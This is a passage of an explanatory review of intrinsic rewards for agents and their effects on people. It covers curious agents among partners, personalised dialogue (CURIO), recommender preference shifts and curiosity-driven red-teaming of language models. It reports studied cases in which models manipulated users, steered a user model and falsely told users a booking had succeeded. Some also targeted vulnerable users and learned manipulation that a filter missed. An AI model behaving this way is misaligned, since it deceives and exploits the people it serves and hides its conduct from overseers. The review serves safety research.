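| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
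| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute measures give more reward for learning less, because they reward each change in the agent's beliefs, and several small changes can add up to more than a single large one. The expected totals for information gain and squared change depend only on where the beliefs start and end. Here, the agent never gets another chance to learn the fourth bit.

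Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible environments is finite and each has a positive initial probability, the undiscounted totals of information gain and squared change always rise when exploration strictly improves. This result doesn't apply to the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. Without a discount, every policy eventually gains the same two bits of information in expectation, so the reward no longer favours inspecting. With a discount or a time limit, the reward favours inspecting again because inspecting yields the information sooner.

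The proof also assumes that the agent starts with a complete list of possible environments and updates its beliefs exactly. Methods such as VIME use neural networks to approximate these beliefs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many environments, but they show that no algorithm can calculate it in general.

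### Best policies and trained agents

These results describe the policies that would earn the most reward, but an agent may learn different ones in training. It usually has to try both startup choices to compare them. If the machine stays the same between episodes, a single inspection during training reveals whether the alarm will ring, even if the final policy never inspects again. Viteri and colleagues note that the training history may therefore contain evidence that the best policy would not collect.

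A new neural network also has not learned how the display works, so it would learn something from playing at first. Training may also never find the best policy, whether that policy is good or bad for exploration. For empowerment, the gap between the exact quantity and a learned estimate can be large. The exact quantity rewards an agent for standing at a working switch, but an estimate from an untrained inverse model may give no reward there.

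In their numerical study, Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for 22 small sets of environments, so this study doesn't test learning either. They measured how well each policy's record could reproduce the results of four-step policies. A score based directly on this reproduction beat squared change in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. They designed the presentation and controls after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over squared change.

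## People and other learning agents in the environment

The screen in the four-room house shows pictures at random, with fixed odds that don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. A person living in the house would be partly predictable, so the agent could learn a good deal about what they would do. People also respond to the agent, which makes some of their behaviour a controllable feature. Because they learn too, the agent's predictions about them can go out of date.

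This last difference matters for any reward based on surprise. When the agent watches the screen, the divergence between its model and the truth falls to zero and stays there. But suppose a robot has learned that a person answers its greeting 90% of the time. The robot's average surprise is 0.33 nats. The person then tires of the robot and answers only 10% of the time. Average surprise jumps to 2.08 nats, 1.76 of which is new divergence. It returns to 0.33 as the model catches up, but each further change of habit raises the reward again.

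### What each reward pays an agent to do to a person

The following comparison is inference from the formulas, not a finding from experiments. Suppose an agent shares a room with one person and can do four things:

- If it leaves the person alone, they do one of four things at random.
- If it greets them, they always wave.
- If it teases them, they react in one of 16 equally likely ways.
- If it shuts the door, it sees only the door from then on.

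No two of these actions ever lead to the same observation, and the agent already has a perfect model of the person.

| Reward | What pays best | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Teasing | 2.77, against 1.39 for leaving the person alone |
| Learning progress | Nothing, until the person changes | 0 |
| Low surprise | Greeting without end, or shutting the door | 0, against −1.39 for leaving the person alone |
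| Empowerment | Keeping the door open | 1.39, against 0 once the door is shut |

An agent rewarded for prediction error has an incentive to provoke people. Someone who reacts unpredictably to teasing is a source of action-dependent noise, like a remote control that brings up random pictures on a TV.

A reward for learning progress encourages the agent to study people and to move on when it has nothing left to learn. This is gentler than rewarding surprise itself, but the agent can still earn reward by changing people's behavior. If it teases someone for a week and they develop new habits, it can earn more reward by learning to predict those habits.

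An agent rewarded for low surprise can avoid people, keep them in a routine or confine them. It earns the same reward for greeting someone forever as for shutting them out. Rhinehart and colleagues designed their niche-creation reward so that an agent can't gain by looking away, but this could be worse for the person. The agent stays uncertain about someone behind a closed door, because they could be doing anything, so it would earn more reward if they couldn't move.

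In Adversarial Surprise, the Control policy would greet the person or shut the door. The Explore policy is rewarded only for what still surprises Control half a turn later, so it would gain nothing from teasing the person if the effects ended at once. It would have to upset the person in a way that a greeting no longer fixes. Explore would provoke the person and Control would calm them, in alternation, and each policy would get better at its part.

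Empowerment rewards the agent for having influence. The agent keeps the door open because it can then choose among four distinguishable outcomes, which gives an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the person would do any of 16 different things on request, empowerment would be at least ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The agent therefore gets a higher reward with an obedient person than with an independent one, even if it never gives an order.

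None of these formulas has a term for the person's wellbeing. They describe ideal agents looking one step ahead, but a trained agent may never discover the most rewarding option.

### Curious agents among scripted companions

Almost all the evidence comes from simulated partners. Real people took part in two studies, one with 12 adults who watched moving robots and one with 264 who watched videos of a robot. No participant in either study interacted with an agent that was learning from an intrinsic reward.

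Burda and colleagues asked how much their curious agents' success at Atari had depended on playing against a fixed computer opponent. They made both players curious in two-player Pong and ignored the score, which is uninformative when the same reward drives both sides. Rallies grew until they exceeded what the emulator could handle, and it began changing the background colours at random and stopped responding to the players.

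The two players evidently did not need to beat each other. But the experiment provides little evidence about curiosity towards another learner, because the players shared the early layers of one network, which chose a joint action for both paddles. The forward model presumably had access to both players' next actions.

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) studied what a curious agent chooses to watch. Their agent stands in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn. Coloured spheres occupy the four quarters of the room, and the agent can see how the spheres behave in only one quarter at a time. Some spheres stay still, move back and forth, or wander at random. Others follow rules modelled on living things: they visit objects, chase one another, copy each other's movements or play peekaboo. The peekaboo sphere hides when the agent stares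 at it, peeks out if the agent keeps staring, and comes back when the agent looks away.

Kim and colleagues proposed a learning-progress reward called γ-Progress, which compares the current model's loss with that of an older one:

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

They don't store past models. After each update, they move the old model's parameters slightly towards the new ones:

θ_old ← γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new

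With γ = 0.9995, the old model is roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates. A simpler version, δ-Progress, uses the model from one update earlier.

The table shows how accurate each agent's model became, relative to that of an agent that turned at random. A value of 1 means the model was no better than the random agent's. The mixed room had one each of the still, periodic, random and animate behaviours, and the noisy room had three random spheres and one animate behaviour. The last column shows how many of the eight animate behaviours led the agent to fixate on noise.

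| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Random Network Distillation (RND) | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 |

The γ-Progress agent spent much more time watching the animate spheres than the other agents did. Its attention to them often rose early and faded once it could predict them, as the formula implies. The prediction-error agent kept watching noise in every case. Ensemble disagreement also did badly. In theory, its models should converge on the same prediction for noise, but Kim and colleagues report that the models did not, perhaps because there were only three.

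The advantage of γ-Progress is large but uncertain, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29 on its two scores, and the learning curves show only the best five of ten runs. The agent also had considerable help from receiving the exact positions of the objects in view instead of images, and from a model already divided into parts that matched which spheres affected each other. "Animate" here means following a complicated rule, and only the peekaboo sphere reacted to being watched.

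In a pilot study, 12 adults wore eye trackers while small robots moved in similar ways. The adults, too, looked mostly at the animate behaviours. The researchers say the pilot is too limited to show which reward best describes human attention.

### A caregiver who responds

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a curious agent in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The agent is a virtual infant with two jointed arms. The caregiver watches the infant until the infant "points", which means facing something with an arm held straight out for five time steps. Pointing at the caregiver starts a game of hide and seek, pointing at the pink ball makes the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green ball makes the caregiver throw it around the room.

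The infant gets no reward for playing. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it started each game, averaged over three runs of 20 million steps:

| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| δ-Progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
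| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

A general reward for novelty or uncertainty can lead an agent to use a gesture that gets another agent to act. This is good behavioural evidence that the agent can control a partner, since random actions started a game less than half as often. It doesn't show that the agent is interested in the partner itself, because the prediction-error agent usually got the caregiver to roll it the ball, then spent most of its time knocking the ball between its own arms, where its model kept making errors.

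γ-Progress was the best reward in the room of spheres, but here it started fewer games than random actions did, while disagreement and RND did best. One possible reason is that the spheres moved whether or not the agent did anything, whereas the infant had to hold a particular pose to start a game. A reward for progress gives an agent little encouragement to look for a game that hasn't started. The earlier success therefore doesn't show that rewarding progress generally draws agents to social partners.

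Another experiment, which used the disagreement reward, varied the share of episodes in which the caregiver responded from 1% to 99%. Infants with attentive caregivers learned to predict the balls and the caregiver much better in lively scenes, and only slightly worse in quiet ones. Infants whose caregiver seldom responded mostly explored their own bodies.

### Rewards for influencing or steadying a partner

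Some rewards refer to other agents explicitly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agent k for changing what agent j does:

c = KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

Agent k's reward compares the distribution of agent j's actions given what k did with the average of that distribution over everything k might have done instead. With several other agents, k's reward is summed over all of them. On average, the reward for influencing one agent equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues describe it as a social form of empowerment.

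Suppose k moves half the time, and j heads north 90% of the time when k moves but only 10% of the time when k stays still. Then k earns 0.37 nats whether it moves or stays still. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero.

The influence reward was tested in two games in which agents collect apples and each does better in the short run by being selfish. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest, the players share a limited stock. Agents that received the influence reward in addition to the games' own rewards ended up with significantly higher collective scores than the comparison agents, which barely learned at all in Harvest.

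In one Cleanup run, the reward for control led to something like honest signalling. The influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so another agent could infer from that movement that there was an apple it couldn't see. This changed what the other agent was likely to do next.

The formula doesn't require influence to be cooperative. An agent that frightened others away from apples could earn the same 0.37 nats, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in noting that influence may be uncooperative. They argue that a separate message channel avoids the problem, because listeners seek only their own task reward and can ignore useless messages. In support, they found that agents influenced more by messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Lying didn't benefit the agents because they met repeatedly and a liar would lose its influence.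 As the paper notes, this may not hold in one-off encounters. It also depends on listeners being able to tell from their own rewards which messages helped them, and people can't always do that.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, instead reward a robot for keeping its partner predictable. The robot never sees the partner's strategy directly, so a network infers a description of it, zⱼ, from the previous interaction. The total reward is

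R = (1 − β) R_task − β d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁)

where d measures how much the strategy has changed since the last interaction and β sets the weight on stability. The idea is that a robot learns its own task more easily when its partner stops changing.

Wang and colleagues' reward is similar to SMiRL, which rewards familiar states. SMiRL compares each state with everything seen so far, so a partner who keeps switching between a few familiar strategies may not seem very surprising. Wang and colleagues compare only consecutive strategies, so every switch reduces the robot's reward.

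In seven simulated tasks, their method did about as well as an agent that could see the partner's true strategy, and in one it did better. In a driving task, it was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. It did this by always overtaking on the left early enough for the other driver to react, which led that driver to keep to the right. SMiRL often failed to stabilise the partner. A version rewarded only for stability learned to keep a partner's signals consistent in a communication task, but never learned to complete the task.

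These partners followed simple rules, each of which included a way to make the partner settle. Wang and colleagues show that stabilising shouldn't reduce the robot's task reward in the long run if the partner settles on a strategy at least as good for the robot as any other. This condition doesn't require the strategy to be good for the partner. They look forward to stabilising human strategies too, but leave open how to do it. The method would matter a great deal with people, since someone can settle into a routine because it suits them or because the robot has blocked the alternatives.

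### Rewards for somebody else's empowerment

A designer can also base the reward on how much control the other party has. Jaques and colleagues describe a hostile video-game character, designed by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), that increases its own empowerment while reducing the player's. It also tries to maximise its influence over where the player ends up, which in simple grid worlds mostly made it stay close to the player.

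Reversing the sign of the reward gives an agent that assists others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, credit Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) with assistants that maximise a human user's empowerment, and Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) with one that maximises another agent's number of choices. Such an assistant doesn't need to work out what the user wants, because having more options helps with most goals. In the room example, it would have a reason to keep the door open for the person. As Yang and colleagues note, this work mostly involves one assistant and one simulated user, so it doesn't show how the assistant affects anyone else nearby.

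Their own study adds a bystander. They use effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual choices carry about where they will be several steps later:

E = I(A; S_H | s)

A is the person's next H actions, and S_H is the state that follows. Suppose a bystander at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right. If the turn determines where they end up, E is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Now suppose the assistant clears a box out of the user's way by pushing it into the left-hand corridor. If the bystander then ends up in the same place whichever way they turn, E is zero.

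To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's discounted empowerment over an episode and compare the total with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Their theorem concerns actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, with the excess adding up to 10 over the episode, and each action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 nats. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by no more than 1.5 nats, the bystander must lose empowerment overall, because 10 × 0.2 is more than 1.5. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, so the experiments have to show whether assistants really behave this way.

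In grid worlds with a user, a bystander and boxes that the assistant could move, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant had no incentive to harm the bystander, but its reward didn't account for the bystander's options. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that a better objective could let a capable assistant help its user with less harm to others.

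The user and bystander were both simulated, and neither learned to work around the assistant. Taken literally, the measure assigns zero effective empowerment to someone who always turns right, so blocking the left-hand corridor wouldn't count as a loss, although it removes a choice they might have wanted later. For the same reason, an assistant that maximises this measure has an incentive to make its user's behaviour more varied, whether or not the user benefits.

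### What people think of a curious robot

The largest study with real people, *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2020), examined how people perceive a robot's curiosity. Its starting point is a robot that inspects boxes for a user. The robot receives a task reward for reporting what is in the requested box, an intrinsic reward for each box it hasn't yet looked into, and a small penalty for each step. The best policy is to look into every box before reporting back if the intrinsic reward is larger than the task reward, and to make only convenient detours if it is slightly smaller.

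The researchers filmed a small wheeled robot acting out detours of this kind and showed the videos online to groups of 72, 72 and 120 people. Viewers rated each robot on five-point scales. In the first group, a robot that did only what it was told scored 4.30 for competence and 3.10 for curiosity. One that also looked into a nearby box scored 3.67 for competence and 3.76 for curiosity. Viewers found all the robots that made detours more intrusive and less likeable, but how far the robot went and whether it made the detour before or after its job made no significant difference.

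A detour looked more competent when the user's next request was for the box the robot had already checked. Some explanations also helped. In the third group, the competence score fell from 4.36 without a detour to 3.42 with one. Reporting what was in the extra box didn't raise the score significantly. Saying that the robot had looked because it was curious raised it to 3.58, and saying that it had thought the information would be useful raised it to 3.76, recovering about a third of the drop.

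These viewers briefly watched somebody else's robot. They didn't have to wait for it, and it wasn't curious about them. The study shows that people notice and dislike even harmless exploration when it interrupts a task, but it doesn't show how they would react if the robot were exploring them.

### Whether curiosity would protect people

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI made to be as curious as possible about the universe would favour humanity's survival, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. The writer Scott Alexander replied that month, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. He added that an AI might learn enough about flourishing people and then turn to something else, and that leaving human society intact may not be the most efficient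 way to study it.

Whether Musk is right depends on what "interesting" means, which differs between reward formulas. If it means hard to predict, random noise can be as interesting as people. A screen of 10 by 10 random black-or-white pixels yields 69 nats of surprise per step. In Kim and colleagues' room, the agents that sought prediction error watched random motion instead of the animate spheres.

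Learning progress seems closer to what Musk has in mind, since it favours things that are complicated but understandable. It is also the reward to which Alexander's objection that the AI would move on applies most directly. The γ-Progress agent attended less to the animate spheres once it could predict them. But those spheres followed fixed rules, whereas people keep inventing things and changing their habits, so people could remain a source of reward for much longer.

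An agent that plans far ahead to maximise what it learns would lose future reward by destroying something it hadn't finished learning about. It would therefore have a reason to keep people around, at least until it expected to learn more by using the same resources another way.

A reward for learning about people gives the agent a reason to preserve them only as a source of information. The agent could get as much reward, or more, by keeping a small sample of people or putting them through disasters to see how they respond as it could by leaving them in peace. A reward for low surprise would be no safer, since it favours people who do nothing unexpected. A reward for empowerment would favour keeping people who respond to the agent, whether or not they remained free to refuse. Alexander's comparison to fruit flies fits these rewards better than Musk's conclusion does, because a reward for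 learning about people doesn't take into account what happens to them in the process.

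## Users of conversation and recommendation systems

A language model starts with no information about what kind of help a new user wants. It can ask, but training often scores only the finished conversation, so a good early question gets no direct credit. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an intrinsic reward for each turn that improves an estimate of the user's type.

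The CURIO method uses four language models. The policy learns to hold the conversation, a second model plays the user, and a third scores the whole conversation at the end, which provides the extrinsic reward. The fourth is a user model. After each reply from the user, it takes the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every possible type of user, such as students who learn best from stories and students who prefer hands-on activities.

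### A bonus for a better guess

One version of the intrinsic reward is the change in the probability that the user model gives to the user's true type. It follows a general recipe called potential-based shaping, in which the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In CURIO, the state is the conversation so far, and Φ can be the probability assigned to the user's true type.

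Suppose there are four types of user and γ = 1. The user model starts with a probability of 0.25 for the true type. This rises to 0.5 after one answer and to 0.9 after another. The bonuses are 0.25 and 0.40, which add up to 0.65. If a confusing exchange after the first answer lowers the probability to 0.3 before it recovers to 0.9, the bonuses are 0.25, −0.20 and 0.60, and the total is still 0.65.

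The policy therefore can't increase its total reward by making the user model less accurate and then correcting it. If the reward were the absolute size of each change, doing this would raise the total from 0.65 to 1.05. Viteri and colleagues found the same weakness in absolute changes of belief when they compared measures of exploration.

### Why shaping can leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a shaping bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials in an episode cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If every episode ends at the same potential, each policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

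They also proved a converse, that for any other kind of bonus there are environments in which the best policy for the new reward does poorly on the original task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who already know certain things about how the environment works.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that weren't differences in potential. In one, an agent on a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. If the reward had been a difference in potential, moving away would have cancelled the gain from moving closer.

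As in the bicycle example, a policy can keep accumulating a plain surprise bonus, because the surprise of a user's reply is never negative and so never cancels earlier bonuses. If the policy asks the user to pick any number from 1 to 97 and the user picks at random, each answer carries 4.57 nats of surprise, however often the policy repeats the question. With a weight of 0.1 on surprise and a task reward of 1 for a good recommendation, three such questions give a bonus of 1.37, more than the reward for the recommendation itself. In some tasks a surprise bonus may leave the best policy unchanged, but a designer has no general guarantee of this.

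### What happens at the end of the conversation

To keep the guarantee, the designer would give every finished conversation the same potential, usually zero. In the example, the policy would then lose 0.9 when the conversation ended, for a total of 0.65 − 0.9 = −0.25. This total would be the same whatever the policy had learned about the user. The bonus would give earlier credit for useful questions without making knowledge of the user valuable in itself.

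Wan and colleagues describe their reward as the improvement in belief after each reply. If the policy keeps that improvement when the conversation ends, it gains 0.65, and it would gain less if it ended with a less certain user model. The theorem no longer applies, because the total depends on the user model at the end of the conversation. The policy is then rewarded for finding out the user's type even when the type makes no difference to the advice.

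This extra incentive is fairly harmless if the reward depends on whether the user model is correct, but it becomes a problem if the reward depends only on how certain the model is. Suppose a student prefers stories, and the user model starts with a probability of 0.5 that the student prefers stories and 0.5 that the student prefers hands-on activities. The table compares a policy that asks a good question with one that steers the conversation until the user model is nearly sure the student prefers hands-on activities.

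| Reward for the change in | Stories rises to 0.9 | Hands-on rises to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true type | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0.59 | −2.30 |
| Certainty (fall in entropy) | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Rewarding certainty gives the policy more reward when it is wrong than when it is right, because it ends up slightly more certain when it is wrong. Using a potential-based formula doesn't prevent this, because a fall in entropy is also a difference in potential. Resetting the potential at the end of each conversation would prevent it, because the policy would then earn the same total whether it was right or wrong.

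Wan and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in training. With rewards based only on certainty, the policy did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. When a student asked for stories, the policy, acting as the teacher, insisted on hands-on activities. They call this "controlling behavior" and think the policy was steering the user model towards classifying every student as the same type. They report that rewards based on the student's true type solved the problem.

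The student's type is fixed in these simulations, but the user model's prediction of that type is a feature the policy can control. Rewarding certainty therefore encourages the policy to control the prediction, whereas rewarding accuracy benefits the policy only when the prediction is correct.

The same remedy is harder to apply to people, whose preferences aren't labeled in advance. A designer could ask users about their preferences before the conversation starts and use the answers as labels. But if the label comes from what the user says or does at the end of the conversation, the policy can influence it. Suppose a student has no strong preference, and the policy persuades them to say that they like hands-on activities. The probability of the "true" type rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the policy gets the same reward of 0.45 that it would get for discovering a preference the student already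 had.

### Results with simulated users

The first of the two tasks is Exercise Recommendation, in which the policy acts as a health adviser. It talks with a user for several turns and then recommends a fitness strategy, succeeding only if the recommendation matches the strategy assigned to the user's profile. The starting model, trained on example conversations, succeeded 54% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end raised the success rate to 68.5%, and adding the curiosity reward raised it to as much as 87.5%.

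Wan and colleagues suggest that the policy without curiosity memorised links between superficial details of users and the strategies it had seen in training. The curious policies did better with new users, which they attribute to learning to ask questions that distinguish types of user. This fits the argument for shaping, since the bonus rewards a question as soon as the answer arrives. But because this task mostly requires identifying the user, the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus helped by making a good policy easier to learn or by adding a separate reward for identifying users.

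In the second task, the policy teaches a topic to students with different learning preferences, and identifying the preference is only part of teaching well. Google's Gemini model compared pairs of conversations and judged which was more personal and which was better overall. Every reward based on the true type improved personalisation. Potential-based rewards harmed quality less than the others did, and only the reward for the logarithm of the true type's probability was rated significantly better in quality than training without curiosity. The paper's claim that the method maintains quality therefore depends on which version of the reward is used.

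Neither training loop included people. A simulated student has a fixed preference that the user model can discover from a few replies, but a real student may not know how they learn best, may answer differently next week, or may tire of the questions. Since a language model also judged the teaching conversations, we can't tell from the results whether people would find the curious teacher more helpful or merely more inquisitive.

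Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, also train a language model through repeated conversations with a simulated user. They want it to adapt to people even when it starts with little information about them. Methods that depend on a long record of past conversations have little data to use in such cases.

### Recommenders and predictable users

Recommendation systems learn from what people choose to read and watch, and Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that they have an incentive to make their users more predictable. A system that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change what they like so that their next clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict, in which case the system could gain by making its users more extreme.

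Clicks are an extrinsic reward, and predictability is only a means of getting more of them. Suppose a user normally clicks on half the articles the system shows, so 100 articles get 50 clicks. If the system instead starts with 20 articles of an unfamiliar kind, the user might click on only 30% of them but develop a taste for them, and then click on 90% of the next 80 articles of that kind. The total would be 6 + 72 = 78 clicks.

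If the system has a perfect model of the user, its average surprise at each click or refusal falls from 0.69 nats to 0.33 when the user goes from clicking on half of the recommendations to clicking on 90%. It falls by the same amount if the user comes to ignore 90% of them, and to zero if the user stops clicking altogether. A recommender rewarded only for low surprise would therefore receive more reward from a user who ignored everything than from one who clicked on 90% of recommendations. Russell's argument, however, is about users who are both predictable and easy to please.

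It also assumes that training accounts for later clicks. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click would never show the 20 unfamiliar articles, because 30% is less than 50%. Many designers train recommenders this way, which might seem to remove the incentive.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an algorithm's incentive to change its own future inputs can return through another part of the training process. The paper calls such a change "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender can cause this shift by changing users' interests or by driving some users away.

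Their main example is meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learning algorithm itself. Suppose a company runs several copies of a recommender, each trained to predict only the next click. Every month, it discards the lowest-scoring copies and duplicates the best ones. A copy whose recommendations happened to make its users more predictable during the month will score well and be duplicated. No copy has to plan ahead, because the monthly selection rewards the later effects of its recommendations.

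In a toy model of content recommendation built by Krueger and colleagues, strong meta-learners improved their performance partly by shifting the population of users. The researchers also designed simple unit tests in which an algorithm that should consider only its immediate reward can gain by changing what comes next. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, both sometimes failed these tests. Both passed when the researchers moved learners between environments, so that a learner didn't benefit from changes it had caused.

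This is good evidence that a hidden incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is in any real recommender. The incentive would also be hard to see in a company's own figures. Suppose half of a service's users click on 90% of what they see and the other half click on 10%. If the second half leave, the average rises from 50% to 90%, even though nobody's interests have changed.

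### Measuring changes in what people like

Russell later looked for a way to detect such changes before a system goes into use, working with Micah Carroll and two other researchers. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they train a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations and use it to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences.

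People's tastes change for many reasons, so predicting a change isn't enough to tell whether it is bad. The paper compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes the designer is willing to accept. Its reference points include what the user liked at the start and what they would have come to like if the system had shown them things at random.

In the example with 100 articles, the recommender looks excellent when judged by the user's final tastes, because they click on 90% of what it shows them. By their original tastes, the same articles score at most 50% and perhaps as low as 30%. The gap suggests that the recommender succeeded partly by changing the user. Training can then penalize recommendations that move users far from the safe shifts.

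In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The learned model's evaluations correlated strongly with the true ones and usually ranked the recommenders in the same order. Because the model learns how preferences change instead of relying on a hand-written formula, the researchers hope it will work on data from real users.

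That step is hard because experimenters know what each simulated user likes but have no such ground truth for real people. The method has to infer people's preferences from their choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose. The reference points are also debatable. Someone who discovers a love of jazz through a recommender has moved away from their original tastes, and random recommendations might never have led them there. A strict penalty would discourage the system from introducing them to jazz.

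A field experiment published in *Science* in November 2025 supports one step in Russell's argument, that a feed can change the people who read it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile political content changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and the researchers chose its direction. The experiment doesn't show that a recommender left to maximise clicks would make people more predictable.

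### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train language models directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up on a reply. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The reward was the simulated user's approval, with no bonus for surprise, predictability or knowledge of the user.

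The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users it had made a reservation when the attempt had failed. In another, a model acting as a therapist encouraged some users' harmful habits because those users rewarded it for doing so.

These behaviours appeared even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to them. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find by sampling. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

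CURIO rewards a model for working out what sort of person it is talking to, and targeting depends on the same ability. A model that gets better at this can give better advice, but it can also find the 2% more quickly. No experiment here combined the two rewards, so it is not known whether curiosity about users would make manipulation worse. That would probably depend on the extrinsic reward, which determines what the model gains from knowing the user's type.

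Wan and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure in their own baseline. When the final reward didn't depend on the student's type, the policy trained without curiosity settled on the "role-playing video" style, which no student preferred but which scored well with the reward model. Both results show that a policy can exploit the person or system that scores it even when it has no intrinsic reward.

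Williams and Carroll also tried two remedies: continuing the model's safety training alongside the user feedback, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. Users who tried the update before its release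 had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

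## Deployed language models as the environment

Developers search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Human testers can try only a tiny share of the conversations a model will have after its release, so researchers also train language models to do the testing. A tester model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. The target is the tester's environment, the prompt is the tester's action, and the answer is its next observation.

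### Rewarding a tester for new prompts

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a novelty reward to this kind of training. Their tester was GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. It receives some starting text z, such as a list of ordinary instructions, and writes a prompt x, to which the target gives an answer y. Training maximises the average of

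R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E log π(x|z) + Σᵢ λᵢ Bᵢ(x)

where π is the tester's policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The terms work as follows:

- R(y) is the probability, according to the classifier, that the answer is toxic. It serves as the extrinsic reward.
- The divergence from π_ref keeps the tester close to the original model, so that it goes on writing natural language.
- The entropy bonus, −log π(x|z), is the surprise of the tester's own prompt under its own policy. It rewards the tester for choosing less predictably.
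- Two novelty rewards, Bᵢ, fall when a prompt resembles those the tester wrote earlier in training. One measures overlapping sequences of words, and the other measures similarity in meaning.

When the target follows instructions, a further term penalises gibberish.

Without the last two terms, the tester repeats itself. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two prompts, which have average toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The policy that maximises the first two terms writes each prompt in proportion to exp(R/β). At β = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, it writes the higher-scoring prompt about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, times as often as the other. Raising β to 0.1 reduces this ratio to 2.7, but the tester then stays close to the original model, which was never good at finding weaknesses. Keeping β at 0.001 and adding the entropy bonus at its weight of 0.01 still leaves a ratio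 of about 8,900.

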